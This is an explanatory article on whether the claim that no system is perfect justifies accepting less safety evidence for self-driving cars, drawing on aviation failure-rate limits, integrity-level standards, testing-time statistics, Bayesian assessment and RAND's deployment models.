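# The "no perfect system" argument in self-driving car safety, and how to define quality for safety-critical machine learning

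## What the "no perfect system" argument says

A self-driving car has an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, including steering, braking and signalling, without a human driver while the system is active. Several companies already run such cars as taxis on public streets in the United States. People who build or regulate these cars often say that no system is perfect. This is true, and harmless on its own. It becomes an argument when someone uses it to argue that a company should have to produce less evidence of safety before it deploys its cars.

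Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, made the remark on 27 October 2025 in an interview at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco. TechCrunch's transportation editor asked her whether the public would tolerate a death caused by a self-driving car if such cars had reduced the number of road deaths. Mawakana replied, "I think that society will", according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. Several headlines reported only that part of her answer. Futurism's *Waymo CEO Says Society Is Ready for One of Its Cars* called it "strikingly mask-off utilitarian discourse", but also described the logic as hard to argue with.

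She went on to say that the challenge was making sure society has "a high enough bar on safety" and holds companies to it. She expected self-driving cars to greatly reduce crashes but not end them, and said companies had to be open about this: "we know it's not perfection." People at Waymo assume that a fatal crash will happen at some point and plan for it. She said the company slows down over safety problems "all the time", and mentioned cars that had blocked emergency vehicles. She was most critical of competitors. Asked which other companies were making the roads safer, she said she did not know, because "they're not telling us what's happening with their fleets". TechCrunch's own report, *Robotaxi companies must do more to prove safety, Waymo co-CEO says* (O'Kane, 2025), led with that complaint.

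In the full exchange, Mawakana granted that one of her company's cars will be in a fatal crash some day, and she asked for more disclosure from the industry, not for leniency. She did not say how safe the cars must be. When a student asked her what "safe enough" means in a later conversation at Stanford's business school (McDowell, 2026), she replied that "safe enough isn't good enough, so I don't know what that means". Her prediction about the public is hard to check so far. A man died in Dallas in August 2026 after hitting a Waymo, but according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026), another car had struck him first and sent him into the Waymo in the opposite lane.

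### The four steps

With every step written out, the argument runs like this:

1. No complex system is free of failure.
2. Human drivers fail too, and they kill people.
3. So zero harm is the wrong thing to demand of a self-driving car.
4. So less assurance is enough before the car goes on the road.

Assurance here means the work and evidence that justify confidence in a safety claim. Asking for less assurance is different from setting a lower safety target, because a company can promise the same low crash rate and offer less support for it.

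Hardly anyone states the last step so directly. The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen come closest to finding it in practice. Their 2024 paper, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describes the view that fewer deaths later would justify more deaths now, and suggests that the industry takes this line indirectly when it works to minimize regulatory oversight and speed up deployment. Less oversight means that fewer outsiders check the evidence, which weakens assurance.

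### Why nobody can specify driving completely

The argument's opening premise is better supported for driving than for most machines. Engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and residual risk as the risk that remains after safety measures. ISO Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, states that "some level of risk is inherent in products or systems". *Risk Management Core* (2023) applies this to driving, noting that a vehicle carries risk even when it behaves exactly as its designers specified. For example, a car that keeps to its lane at a legal speed can still hit a child who runs out from between two parked vans.

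Designers narrow the problem by fixing an operational design domain (ODD), which sets the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. A taxi service might exclude snow or motorways. But the list of things that can happen inside the domain remains open-ended. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes driving situations as a long-tailed distribution, in which some are very common, a great many are rare, and new ones appear as the world changes. Developers usually close a gap by adding a function, such as one that recognizes and locates sirens, but this doesn't address the other rare situations. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026) concludes that the requirements for such a vehicle are necessarily incomplete, and so is any check that the vehicle meets them or that they were the right ones.

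Self-driving cars can cause problems even when nothing in them breaks, as a power cut in San Francisco showed. Waymo's cars request remote guidance when they meet a dead traffic light, which is sensible when only one light is out. When an entire section of the city lost power, the requests overwhelmed the remote staff, and many cars stopped and blocked traffic. According to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), a Waymo attorney explained that the usual safeguard had been counterproductive. The company has since concluded that in such conditions a car should sometimes treat the junction as a four-way stop and proceed without waiting for guidance.

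Learned components, such as pedestrian detectors, add a further difficulty because their behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, adopt the definition in ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles, under which an AI model produces its inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". An inspector has no written rule for "pedestrian" to check. Small changes in the input can also produce large changes in the output. In the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), Simon Burton, then a safety expert at Bosch, gave the example of a network that might put the probability of a pedestrian at 83% in one video frame and at 26% in the next, with 67% for a road sign, even though the two frames look the same to a person.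 *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) attributes part of the problem to these models learning correlations in their data rather than causes.

Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the problem comes from the open road rather than from machine learning, and would remain if programmers had written every line of the software by hand.

### From zero harm to less evidence

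The third step follows from the two premises with one modest assumption about values, that a requirement is bad if nothing can meet it and enforcing it leaves people with something more dangerous. Suppose a regulator banned every self-driving car that might ever kill someone. Human drivers would make those trips instead, and more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, according to *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), an article from the policy research institute RAND.

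Some people do demand perfection. In the week of the Mawakana interview, after a Waymo had allegedly run over a cat, a Semafor columnist thought the company could face a shutdown over a single death and that in many situations "AI has to be perfect". Some legal drafting also tends toward this standard. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) distinguishes an absolute notion of safety, which tolerates no risk, from a relative one, which tolerates a sufficiently low risk. It warns that rules based on the absolute notion could leave developers in legal uncertainty or, at worst, keep the technology off the road. Even Koopman, a persistent critic of the industry, writes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that self-driving cars "need not have zero crash rates" to be good enough for the road.

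The argument fails when it concludes that less assurance is enough, because its premises are about how much harm to tolerate, not how much evidence to require. Those premises are equally true of a good car and a terrible one. Even a car that ran a red light every day would be an imperfect system in a world of imperfect drivers. We need assurance to tell the two cars apart, so premises that are true of both cannot show that less of it is enough.

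Standards for self-driving cars define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. They do not ask for proof that a car will never fail; if they did, dropping that demand would reduce the proof required. Under this definition, somebody has to state an acceptance criterion, which is a condition, numerical or not, that the residual risk must meet. The developer makes a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. Under the UN rules that UN News (2026) describes, manufacturers must demonstrate that their system "poses no unreasonable risk". A companion proposal for a global regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes, calls for a comprehensive safety case. The acceptance criterion already allows for imperfection, so imperfection does not also justify weaker evidence that the car meets it.

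People can accept that no system is perfect and reach the opposite conclusion. Burton wrote that "a perfect assurance argument will never be possible during design time", and recommended continuous monitoring on the road and different kinds of sensor to compensate for each other's weaknesses. Nolte and colleagues also ask for diligent monitoring, with processes that can ground the whole fleet in severe cases.

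So the conclusion needs a further premise, and there are at least three candidates. The most familiar is that delay leads to more deaths. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety regulator NHTSA, asked, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" This is a serious consideration, but it counts in favour of a particular car only if that car is safer than the drivers it replaces, or soon will be. The missing evidence would have shown, among other things, whether this was so. The RAND article, which largely argues for early deployment, also reports that there was no accepted method for telling whether a given model had reached a safety threshold.

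Another possible premise is that the evidence can come after deployment. Mawakana has said that self-driving technology "cannot be completed in a lab", and John Maddox of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the forum where Waymo's attorney also spoke that without learning from operations "we will never, ever get better". Both are probably right that some lessons can be learned only on real streets, but the people on those streets bear the risk in the meantime. Koopman and Widen call this an ethically controversial transfer of risk from future road users to present ones. The premise also assumes that the company will notice its failures, report them and stop the cars when it should.

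One might instead argue that safety cannot be proven before deployment, because fatal crashes are so rare that no test fleet could drive enough miles. This is largely correct for fatality statistics, but it does not settle what to do about the missing evidence. A regulator could accept less evidence, ask for other kinds, such as design analysis and rates of minor crashes, or allow only a small fleet in an easy ODD until the miles accumulate.

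### Three questions in one phrase

"No system is perfect" is usually a reply to the question "How safe is safe enough?", which combines three questions. The first is how low the failure rate must be, meaning the expected number of failures of a stated kind per mile, hour or demand. Aviation engineers answer this with numbers. The second is how sure we must be that the rate is that low. The third is whether some failures are unacceptable at any rate. The impossibility of perfection is a good answer to someone who says the failure rate must be zero, but it has no bearing on how sure we must be that the rate is low enough.

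A made-up example shows the difference between the rate and the confidence. Suppose human drivers on certain streets have two serious crashes per million miles, and two self-driving cars have the following records on the same streets.

| | Miles driven | Serious crashes | Estimated crashes per million miles | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 1 million | 1 | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
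| Car B | 100 million | 100 | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

Each car appears to be twice as safe as a human driver, and a press release could describe both that way. The intervals assume that crashes happen independently and at a constant rate (a Poisson process). On that assumption, Car B is safer than the human benchmark, but Car A might be safer or might be nearly three times as dangerous. A car that crashed at the human rate would average two crashes per million miles, and the chance that it would have one or none in its first million is e<sup>−2</sup>(1 + 2), about 41%.

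The problem is much worse with deaths. Koopman and Widen put the American rate at about one death per 74 million miles and noted that robotaxi companies were then claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. A car as deadly as the average human driver would have about a 96% chance of driving three million miles without killing anyone, and a car ten times as deadly would still have about a 67% chance. Fleets have grown a good deal since, but Koopman still found in the more recent essay that no company had enough data for a credible conclusion about fatality rates.

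How confident to be also depends on more than the number of miles driven. The figures for Car B describe the software that drove those miles, so they are weaker evidence after a major update. The assumption of independence can also be wrong, because every car in a fleet has in effect the same driver. Koopman and Widen list a large power cut among the events that could make hundreds of cars fail together. Something close to this later happened in San Francisco, though fortunately the result was a traffic jam. Confidence should also depend on who counted the crashes and whether anyone outside the company could check the count.

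Koopman uses a thought experiment to show that some failures might be unacceptable however rare they are. In the scenario, every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight, and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. All 10,000 are children in marked school crosswalks, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman stresses that he does not expect this to happen. He argues that the public would reject this outcome, with good reason, despite the fall in total deaths. A reader who counts only totals could answer that the 30,000 people saved matter just as much. Crash statistics cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what people ought to accept.

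Regulators already make such judgements on a smaller scale. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether a software fix had stopped them from passing school buses that had halted with red lights flashing. Waymo's recall filing had reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

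## Aviation: how engineers set an acceptable failure rate

Aviation regulators accepted long ago that airliners will sometimes crash, and worked out how rare each kind of failure has to be. For a failure that would destroy an aircraft, the usual limit is an average of one per billion flight hours, or 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. Manufacturers have to show that they meet this limit, which is often harder than setting it.

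### Where the one-in-a-billion limit comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. According to an appendix in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), British regulators in the 1960s used the accident record to put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents. If a new aircraft's systems did no worse, they would cause at most one severe accident per ten million hours.

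That total was awkward to use, because nobody could check it without analysing every system on the aircraft and adding up the results. So the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, such as the loss of all pitch control, and gave each one an equal share:

10<sup>−6</sup> × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour

The accident rate and the one-tenth share are rounded from data, but the figure of 100 failure conditions is a choice. An older European version of the guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, states that it is assumed "arbitrarily". With 1,000 conditions, the limit would have been 10<sup>−10</sup>. The equal split among conditions is also a convenience, since some failures are much easier to prevent than others.

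Regulators also had to choose how safe new aircraft should be compared with old ones, which they could not determine from accident data alone. According to the FAA, they set the target at the existing record. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems were causing about four accidents per ten million hours, and regulators set the target at one because an objective should improve safety. On those figures, keeping to the existing record would have given an acceptable failure rate of 4 × 10<sup>−9</sup>.

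The 10<sup>−9</sup> limit is very demanding, but it isn't zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimate that at this rate a given failure has about a 10% chance of happening even once among 1,000 aircraft in 30 years. If those aircraft had 100 such failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, one would expect about ten catastrophes over the same period.

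Less severe failures may happen more often:

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Upper limit, average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| Major | Much smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10<sup>−9</sup> |

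A manufacturer must show more than a calculated probability of 10<sup>−9</sup>. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The calculation is also of little value if experience shows that the failure does happen. One FAA example combines a failure that is immediately apparent with another that can stay hidden for 1,000 hours. The chance of having both on a 2.5-hour flight is about one in a billion, but the design does not comply because the hidden failure has a probability of 4 in 1,000 and the rule allows at most 1 in 1,000.

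The FAA also says that when a manufacturer can't validate an important analysis, "extra conservatism should be built into either the analysis or the design". In the "no perfect system" argument, the difficulty of getting evidence is instead a reason to require less of it.

This method depends on engineers rating the severity of each failure correctly. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, Boeing had rated unwanted activation of its MCAS flight-control software as less than catastrophic and had allowed the software to act on data from a single sensor. Congress passed a law in response, and the 2024 guidance carries out one of its instructions, that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilot response times.

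### Integrity levels in industry and cars

Other industries sort safety functions into levels, with a failure target for each. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The targets are hourly failure rates for functions that work continuously or often, and probabilities of failure per demand for functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown.

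| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure per demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> |
| SIL 2 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup> |
| SIL 3 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> | 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| SIL 4 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> |

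The car industry's counterpart is ISO 26262, which has automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) from A to D. Engineers assign a level by rating how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the people involved could avoid it. In a robotaxi, nobody in the car is ready to take the wheel, so the last rating does less to lower the level. The hardware target is fewer than 10<sup>−8</sup> failures per hour for ASIL D and fewer than 10<sup>−7</sup> for ASIL C. The ASIL C figure is only a recommendation for ASIL B, and ASIL A has no target.

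The ASIL D limit would fall in the SIL 4 band, but the scales do not convert directly, because the two standards assign levels by different methods. The ASIL D limit is ten times looser than aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, and one safety function in each car failed at exactly the ASIL D limit, the fleet would have three or four such failures a year.

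These hardware targets cover random faults, such as a worn connector or a memory chip corrupted by radiation. Manufacturers know from experience how often such parts fail and can combine the rates. Software doesn't wear out. A mistake in the code is in every copy from the first day, and it causes a failure whenever the software receives inputs that trigger it. The standards therefore govern how rigorously engineers develop software. At higher levels, engineers must do more verification and testing, with more independent checking. Aviation does much the same, since nobody can test every state of a complex system.

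It is much less clear what failure rate this rigour achieves. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what they could claim about software built to a given level. A developer can follow every practice for SIL 4 without showing that the software fails less than once in 100 million hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, but also recognizes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

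### Three ways to decide how much risk to tolerate

An integrity level only makes sense once someone has decided how much overall risk to tolerate. EN 50126, the European railway standard, describes three rules for deciding this, which come from Britain, France and Germany.

The British rule is that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Its best-known source is a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner who died when the side of an unsupported underground road gave way. The court held that the employer had to weigh the danger against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and could leave out a precaution only if these were grossly disproportionate to the danger. So a mine that is already safer than average must still install props if they cost little relative to the risk they remove.

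The principle of keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) gives developers a reason to measure software failures even when no standard requires it. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that developers who can quantify reliability but only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Developers can't easily judge whether another safeguard is worth its cost unless they know how often the software fails without it.

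The French rule, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"), requires a new transport system to carry no more overall risk than an equivalent existing one. If a city replaces its metro with driverless trains, the new line may have more accidents at the doors than the old one, as long as fewer collisions make up for them. This permits risk transfer, in which total risk falls but some group is worse off, as in Koopman's school-crosswalk example.

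Germany's contribution is minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), which starts from the death rate of the safest age group. The standard takes this as 2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> deaths per person per year, for children between 5 and 15. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that, on the reasoning that a person may be exposed to about 20 such systems:

2 × 10<sup>−4</sup> ÷ 20 = 10<sup>−5</sup> deaths per person per year

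For a commuter who spends 500 hours a year on a train, that comes to 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour. Unlike GAMAB, MEM limits the risk to each individual, so a railway can't offset a higher risk to some passengers with a lower risk to others. But the fraction of one twentieth is a choice, much like the figure of 100 failure conditions in aviation.

The rules can give different results for the same train line. A line with a risk of 10<sup>−6</sup> per passenger per year easily satisfies MEM, but it fails GAMAB if the line it replaces was safer, and it fails ALARP if a cheap barrier would reduce the risk further.

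### How long a test would have to run

Developers might hope to bypass the question of rigour by running the software until its failure rate is clear. The length of such a test is easy to work out if failures are independent and happen at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of running for T hours without a failure is then e<sup>−λT</sup>. To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below λ, the testers need a test so long that a system failing at rate λ would pass it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e<sup>−λT</sup> equal to 1 − C and solving for T gives:

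T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so supporting a claim of 10<sup>−9</sup> failures per hour takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one unit, or 342 years for 1,000 units running continuously. At 99% confidence, it takes 4.6 billion hours. If the system fails once during the test and the testers continue with the same software, the 95% requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

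In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for a practical way to measure very low failure rates. Their example was a system with a 10<sup>−9</sup> chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about 10<sup>−10</sup> per hour. One unit would run for over a million years on average before failing. Even with 10,000 units on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

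One possible shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one program, the failure probability per input dropped from 98% to below 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the fitted trend continued, they would have to remove 23 to reach the target, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing. Progress slows because testing tends to find the common bugs first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

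Another idea is to have separate teams write the same program and use the majority output. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

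Butler and Finelli show why developers cannot test their own versions for independence when failure rates are very low. If versions each fail once per 100,000 hours and fail together once per ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Developers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate about 300 times lower than the true one.

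Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with some belief about the system and updates it on the evidence. An observer with no initial opinion who sees a system run for T hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another T hours without failing. That observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free operation before giving even odds of a billion more.

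A good record with earlier products gives only limited confidence in the next one. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. A mathematical proof shows only that a program matches a formal description, which can leave out something about the real world. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining these sources of evidence gives more confidence than any of them alone, but not enough to show that a system meets the required failure rate.

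Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini rejected a convenient conclusion that some people had drawn from this work, that regulators are right to certify software without a demonstration of 10<sup>−9</sup> because nobody can provide one. That reasoning closely resembles the argument about self-driving cars. In their view, society can deploy the system with limited confidence, decide not to deploy it, or set a less strict requirement, at least at first. They wanted any decision to relax the requirement made openly, as a social and political judgement about acceptable risk, without "stretching the technical evidence beyond what it could prove".

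They also said that the lowest failure rate developers can claim is not fixed, since it depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect. Faster computers had already made much longer simulated tests feasible. Confidence in the results of those tests depends on the simulator, including whether it can detect a wrong answer.

The best defence of existing practice is that airliners are very safe. The FAA has kept its failure-rate limits since the 1970s because it judges the safety of aircraft in service to be acceptable. This safety record is evidence that rigorous development and fail-safe design work better than anyone could prove in advance. It is weaker evidence for a new kind of system, because confidence in conventional machines often comes from changing trusted designs in small steps. Strigini (2025) also writes more generally, in *Undependable dependability claims, and the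 regulators' plight*, that expensive studies that find accidents sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong".

### Combining prior evidence with experience

If testing can't provide enough confidence in a system, the rest has to come from what engineers know beforehand. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, and few could justify such a detailed belief. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its design goal. It then considers every set of prior beliefs consistent with that statement and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

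For a test without failures, the least favourable case is simple. The 90% sits exactly at the design goal, with no credit for doing better, and the other 10% sits just above the rate that the developer wants to rule out, where a bad system is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. Call the goal ε, the claimed limit p, the prior confidence θ and the final confidence C. For the very small rates in question, the amount of failure-free operation needed is approximately:

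n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to self-driving cars. The claim to be assessed was that a car has no more fatal events per mile than human drivers, and the design goal was one-hundredth of the human rate. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets that goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident in the claim, compared with 275 million by the classical formula that RAND used. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million.

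Zhao and colleagues suggest that a justified 90% figure could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car. If the subsystem uses no machine learning, engineers can verify it by established methods and base the figure on how often similar systems, verified in the same way, turned out to be sound.

The same beliefs would not make a claim of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour practical to test. With 90% prior confidence in a goal of 10<sup>−11</sup>, the formula gives about 750 million hours, which is a quarter of the classical figure but still some 86,000 years for one unit. If the prior confidence is 95%, the formula requires no testing. The method makes the role of prior evidence explicit, but somebody still has to examine that evidence as critically as the test results, because an overconfident developer could otherwise choose θ to get the answer they wanted.

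Software updates make it harder to show that a car is safe. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and the company releases a new version. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, which is more than the original version did, because the assessor had a strong belief about the first version's design goal and now has only a comparison with that version. A move to a new city raises the same problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) notes that companies often either reuse all of their earlier evidence or discard it, and proposes giving it partial weight.

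*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) found that when tests might not be independent, a long run without failures can eventually reduce the confidence an assessor should have in the software. One explanation is that a perfect record may mean the tests were too much alike.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. If the log counts failures without recording their type, even an analysis meant to be cautious can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

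They also describe a way to use these methods during deployment, which Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. A company starts with limited operation, uses each period without failure to make a cautious prediction about the next, and expands operation as the evidence accumulates.

### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation's usual methods for assuring software rely heavily on tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. This doesn't work for learned components, so regulators and manufacturers are still looking for other evidence.

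The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning as a concept paper. The paper's second issue covers two levels of system, those that support a person's work and those that work in a team with a person. A taxi with nobody at the controls would go beyond both levels. In 2026 EASA proposed a third issue and invited comments until 12 August.

The aerospace industry's standard for machine learning is behind schedule. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main document, ED-324/ARP6983, covers how to develop and assure aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on a draft, and slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. As of December 2026, the committee's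 page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The committee plans to follow it in June 2027 with supporting information, example uses and an analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

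## The RAND models: the case for deploying imperfect cars early

Collecting evidence takes time, and while regulators wait for it, people keep driving and some of them die in crashes. Self-driving cars may have prevented some of those deaths, and in 2017 RAND estimated how many. A year earlier, it had calculated how far the cars would have to drive to prove they are safe, and the distance was far more than any test fleet could cover. Together the two studies seem to make a strong case for early deployment, because waiting leads to more deaths and the proof of safety cannot arrive in time.

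### The cost of waiting

RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares rules for when the public may start using self-driving cars. A permissive rule allows them once their death rate is 10% below that of the average human driver. Stricter rules require the rate to be 75% or 90% lower.

The study's model does not forecast anything. As Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, its users supply the assumptions: how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when and how widely people adopt self-driving cars, whether these make people travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether makers can upgrade cars already on the road. The model then estimates deaths for each year with and without the new cars. If total travel stays the same, the lives saved in a year are roughly:

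total miles × share driven by self-driving cars × (human death rate − self-driving death rate)

Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles. At those rates, self-driving cars that are 10% safer and do a tenth of the driving would save about 330 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and do four-fifths of the driving would save about 23,500. A small safety advantage at launch therefore saves relatively few lives by itself, and most of the benefit comes decades later, when the cars are both safer and common.

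Kalra and Groves ran the model on 500 possible futures. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives than the permissive rule, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short term, the permissive rule did better in nearly all conditions. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the permissive rule could save thousands more lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30.

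RAND illustrated this with two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, do 80% of the driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, so sales start in 2040. These cars do 80% of the driving after 30 years and save 580,000 lives by 2070. From 2040 on, the cars are about equally safe in both scenarios, so the difference in lives saved after that comes from how many people use them. In this example, wide use makes nearly perfect cars available only about five years sooner, and the head start in adoption seems to matter more.

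Nobody could buy a self-driving car in 2020. Companies have instead introduced the technology as taxis that they own and maintain in selected cities. Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion when Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020. The Waymo fleet that NHTSA was examining in November 2026 had 2,895 vehicles, far fewer than RAND assumed in its models.

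In the RAND study, waiting came close to matching early deployment only if cars improved quickly without wide use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible. Companies have since worked on their cars with fairly small fleets and extensive simulation, so progress may depend less on wide use than it seemed to in 2017.

Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, while she worked on the study. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had any influence on the study. The model's inputs are open, so readers who distrust the result can substitute their own.

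### How far a car must drive to prove itself

To apply the permissive rule, someone must find out whether a car is 10% safer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock showed why driving the car and counting the deaths does not work.

They started from the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013, which is the rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles used above. The testing-time formula from aviation, with miles in place of hours, then gives the distance a car must drive without killing anyone to support 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers:

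−ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. That distance is shorter when the human death rate used as the benchmark is higher, because it is easier to show that a car matches worse drivers. It would be 173 million miles at the 1994 rate of 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and about 222 million at the more recent rate that Koopman and Widen used, one death per 74 million miles.

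A run without deaths is also the least demanding case. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances for harder questions, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths:

| What the driving would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
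| The rate to within 20%, if it is about the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These numbers support the case for early launch in one way. A car with half the human death rate would have about a 78% chance of killing at least one person in 275 million miles and failing the test, so a regulator who required the test would reject most such cars. Kalra and Paddock call rejecting a good car a serious error because it needlessly prolongs the risks of human driving.

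But the same formula makes the permissive rule hard to apply, because nobody could use deaths to tell a car that just meets RAND's 10% threshold from one that is slightly worse than a human driver. A car that is truly 10% safer would need to drive about 51 billion miles to show from deaths that it is safer at all, which would take the fleet of a hundred cars more than 2,300 years. A car that is truly 75% safer could show this in about 700 million miles, in a test that allowed up to three deaths.

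Injuries and crashes happen often enough to compare self-driving cars with human drivers, but the comparison has to be fair. Another engineer remarked that a hundred cars could provide enough data on crashes by driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that they must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers. A taxi fleet that avoids snow and motorways doesn't meet that requirement. Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, which makes their record look better than it is.

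Kalra and Paddock asked for other kinds of evidence, including simulation and pilot studies, rather than less evidence. They also asked for regulation that changes on a planned schedule as knowledge grows.

### Getting by with less driving

In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car-parts supplier Continental assess ten ways to reduce the test driving needed to measure residual risk. Several of these methods count events that are more common than crashes.

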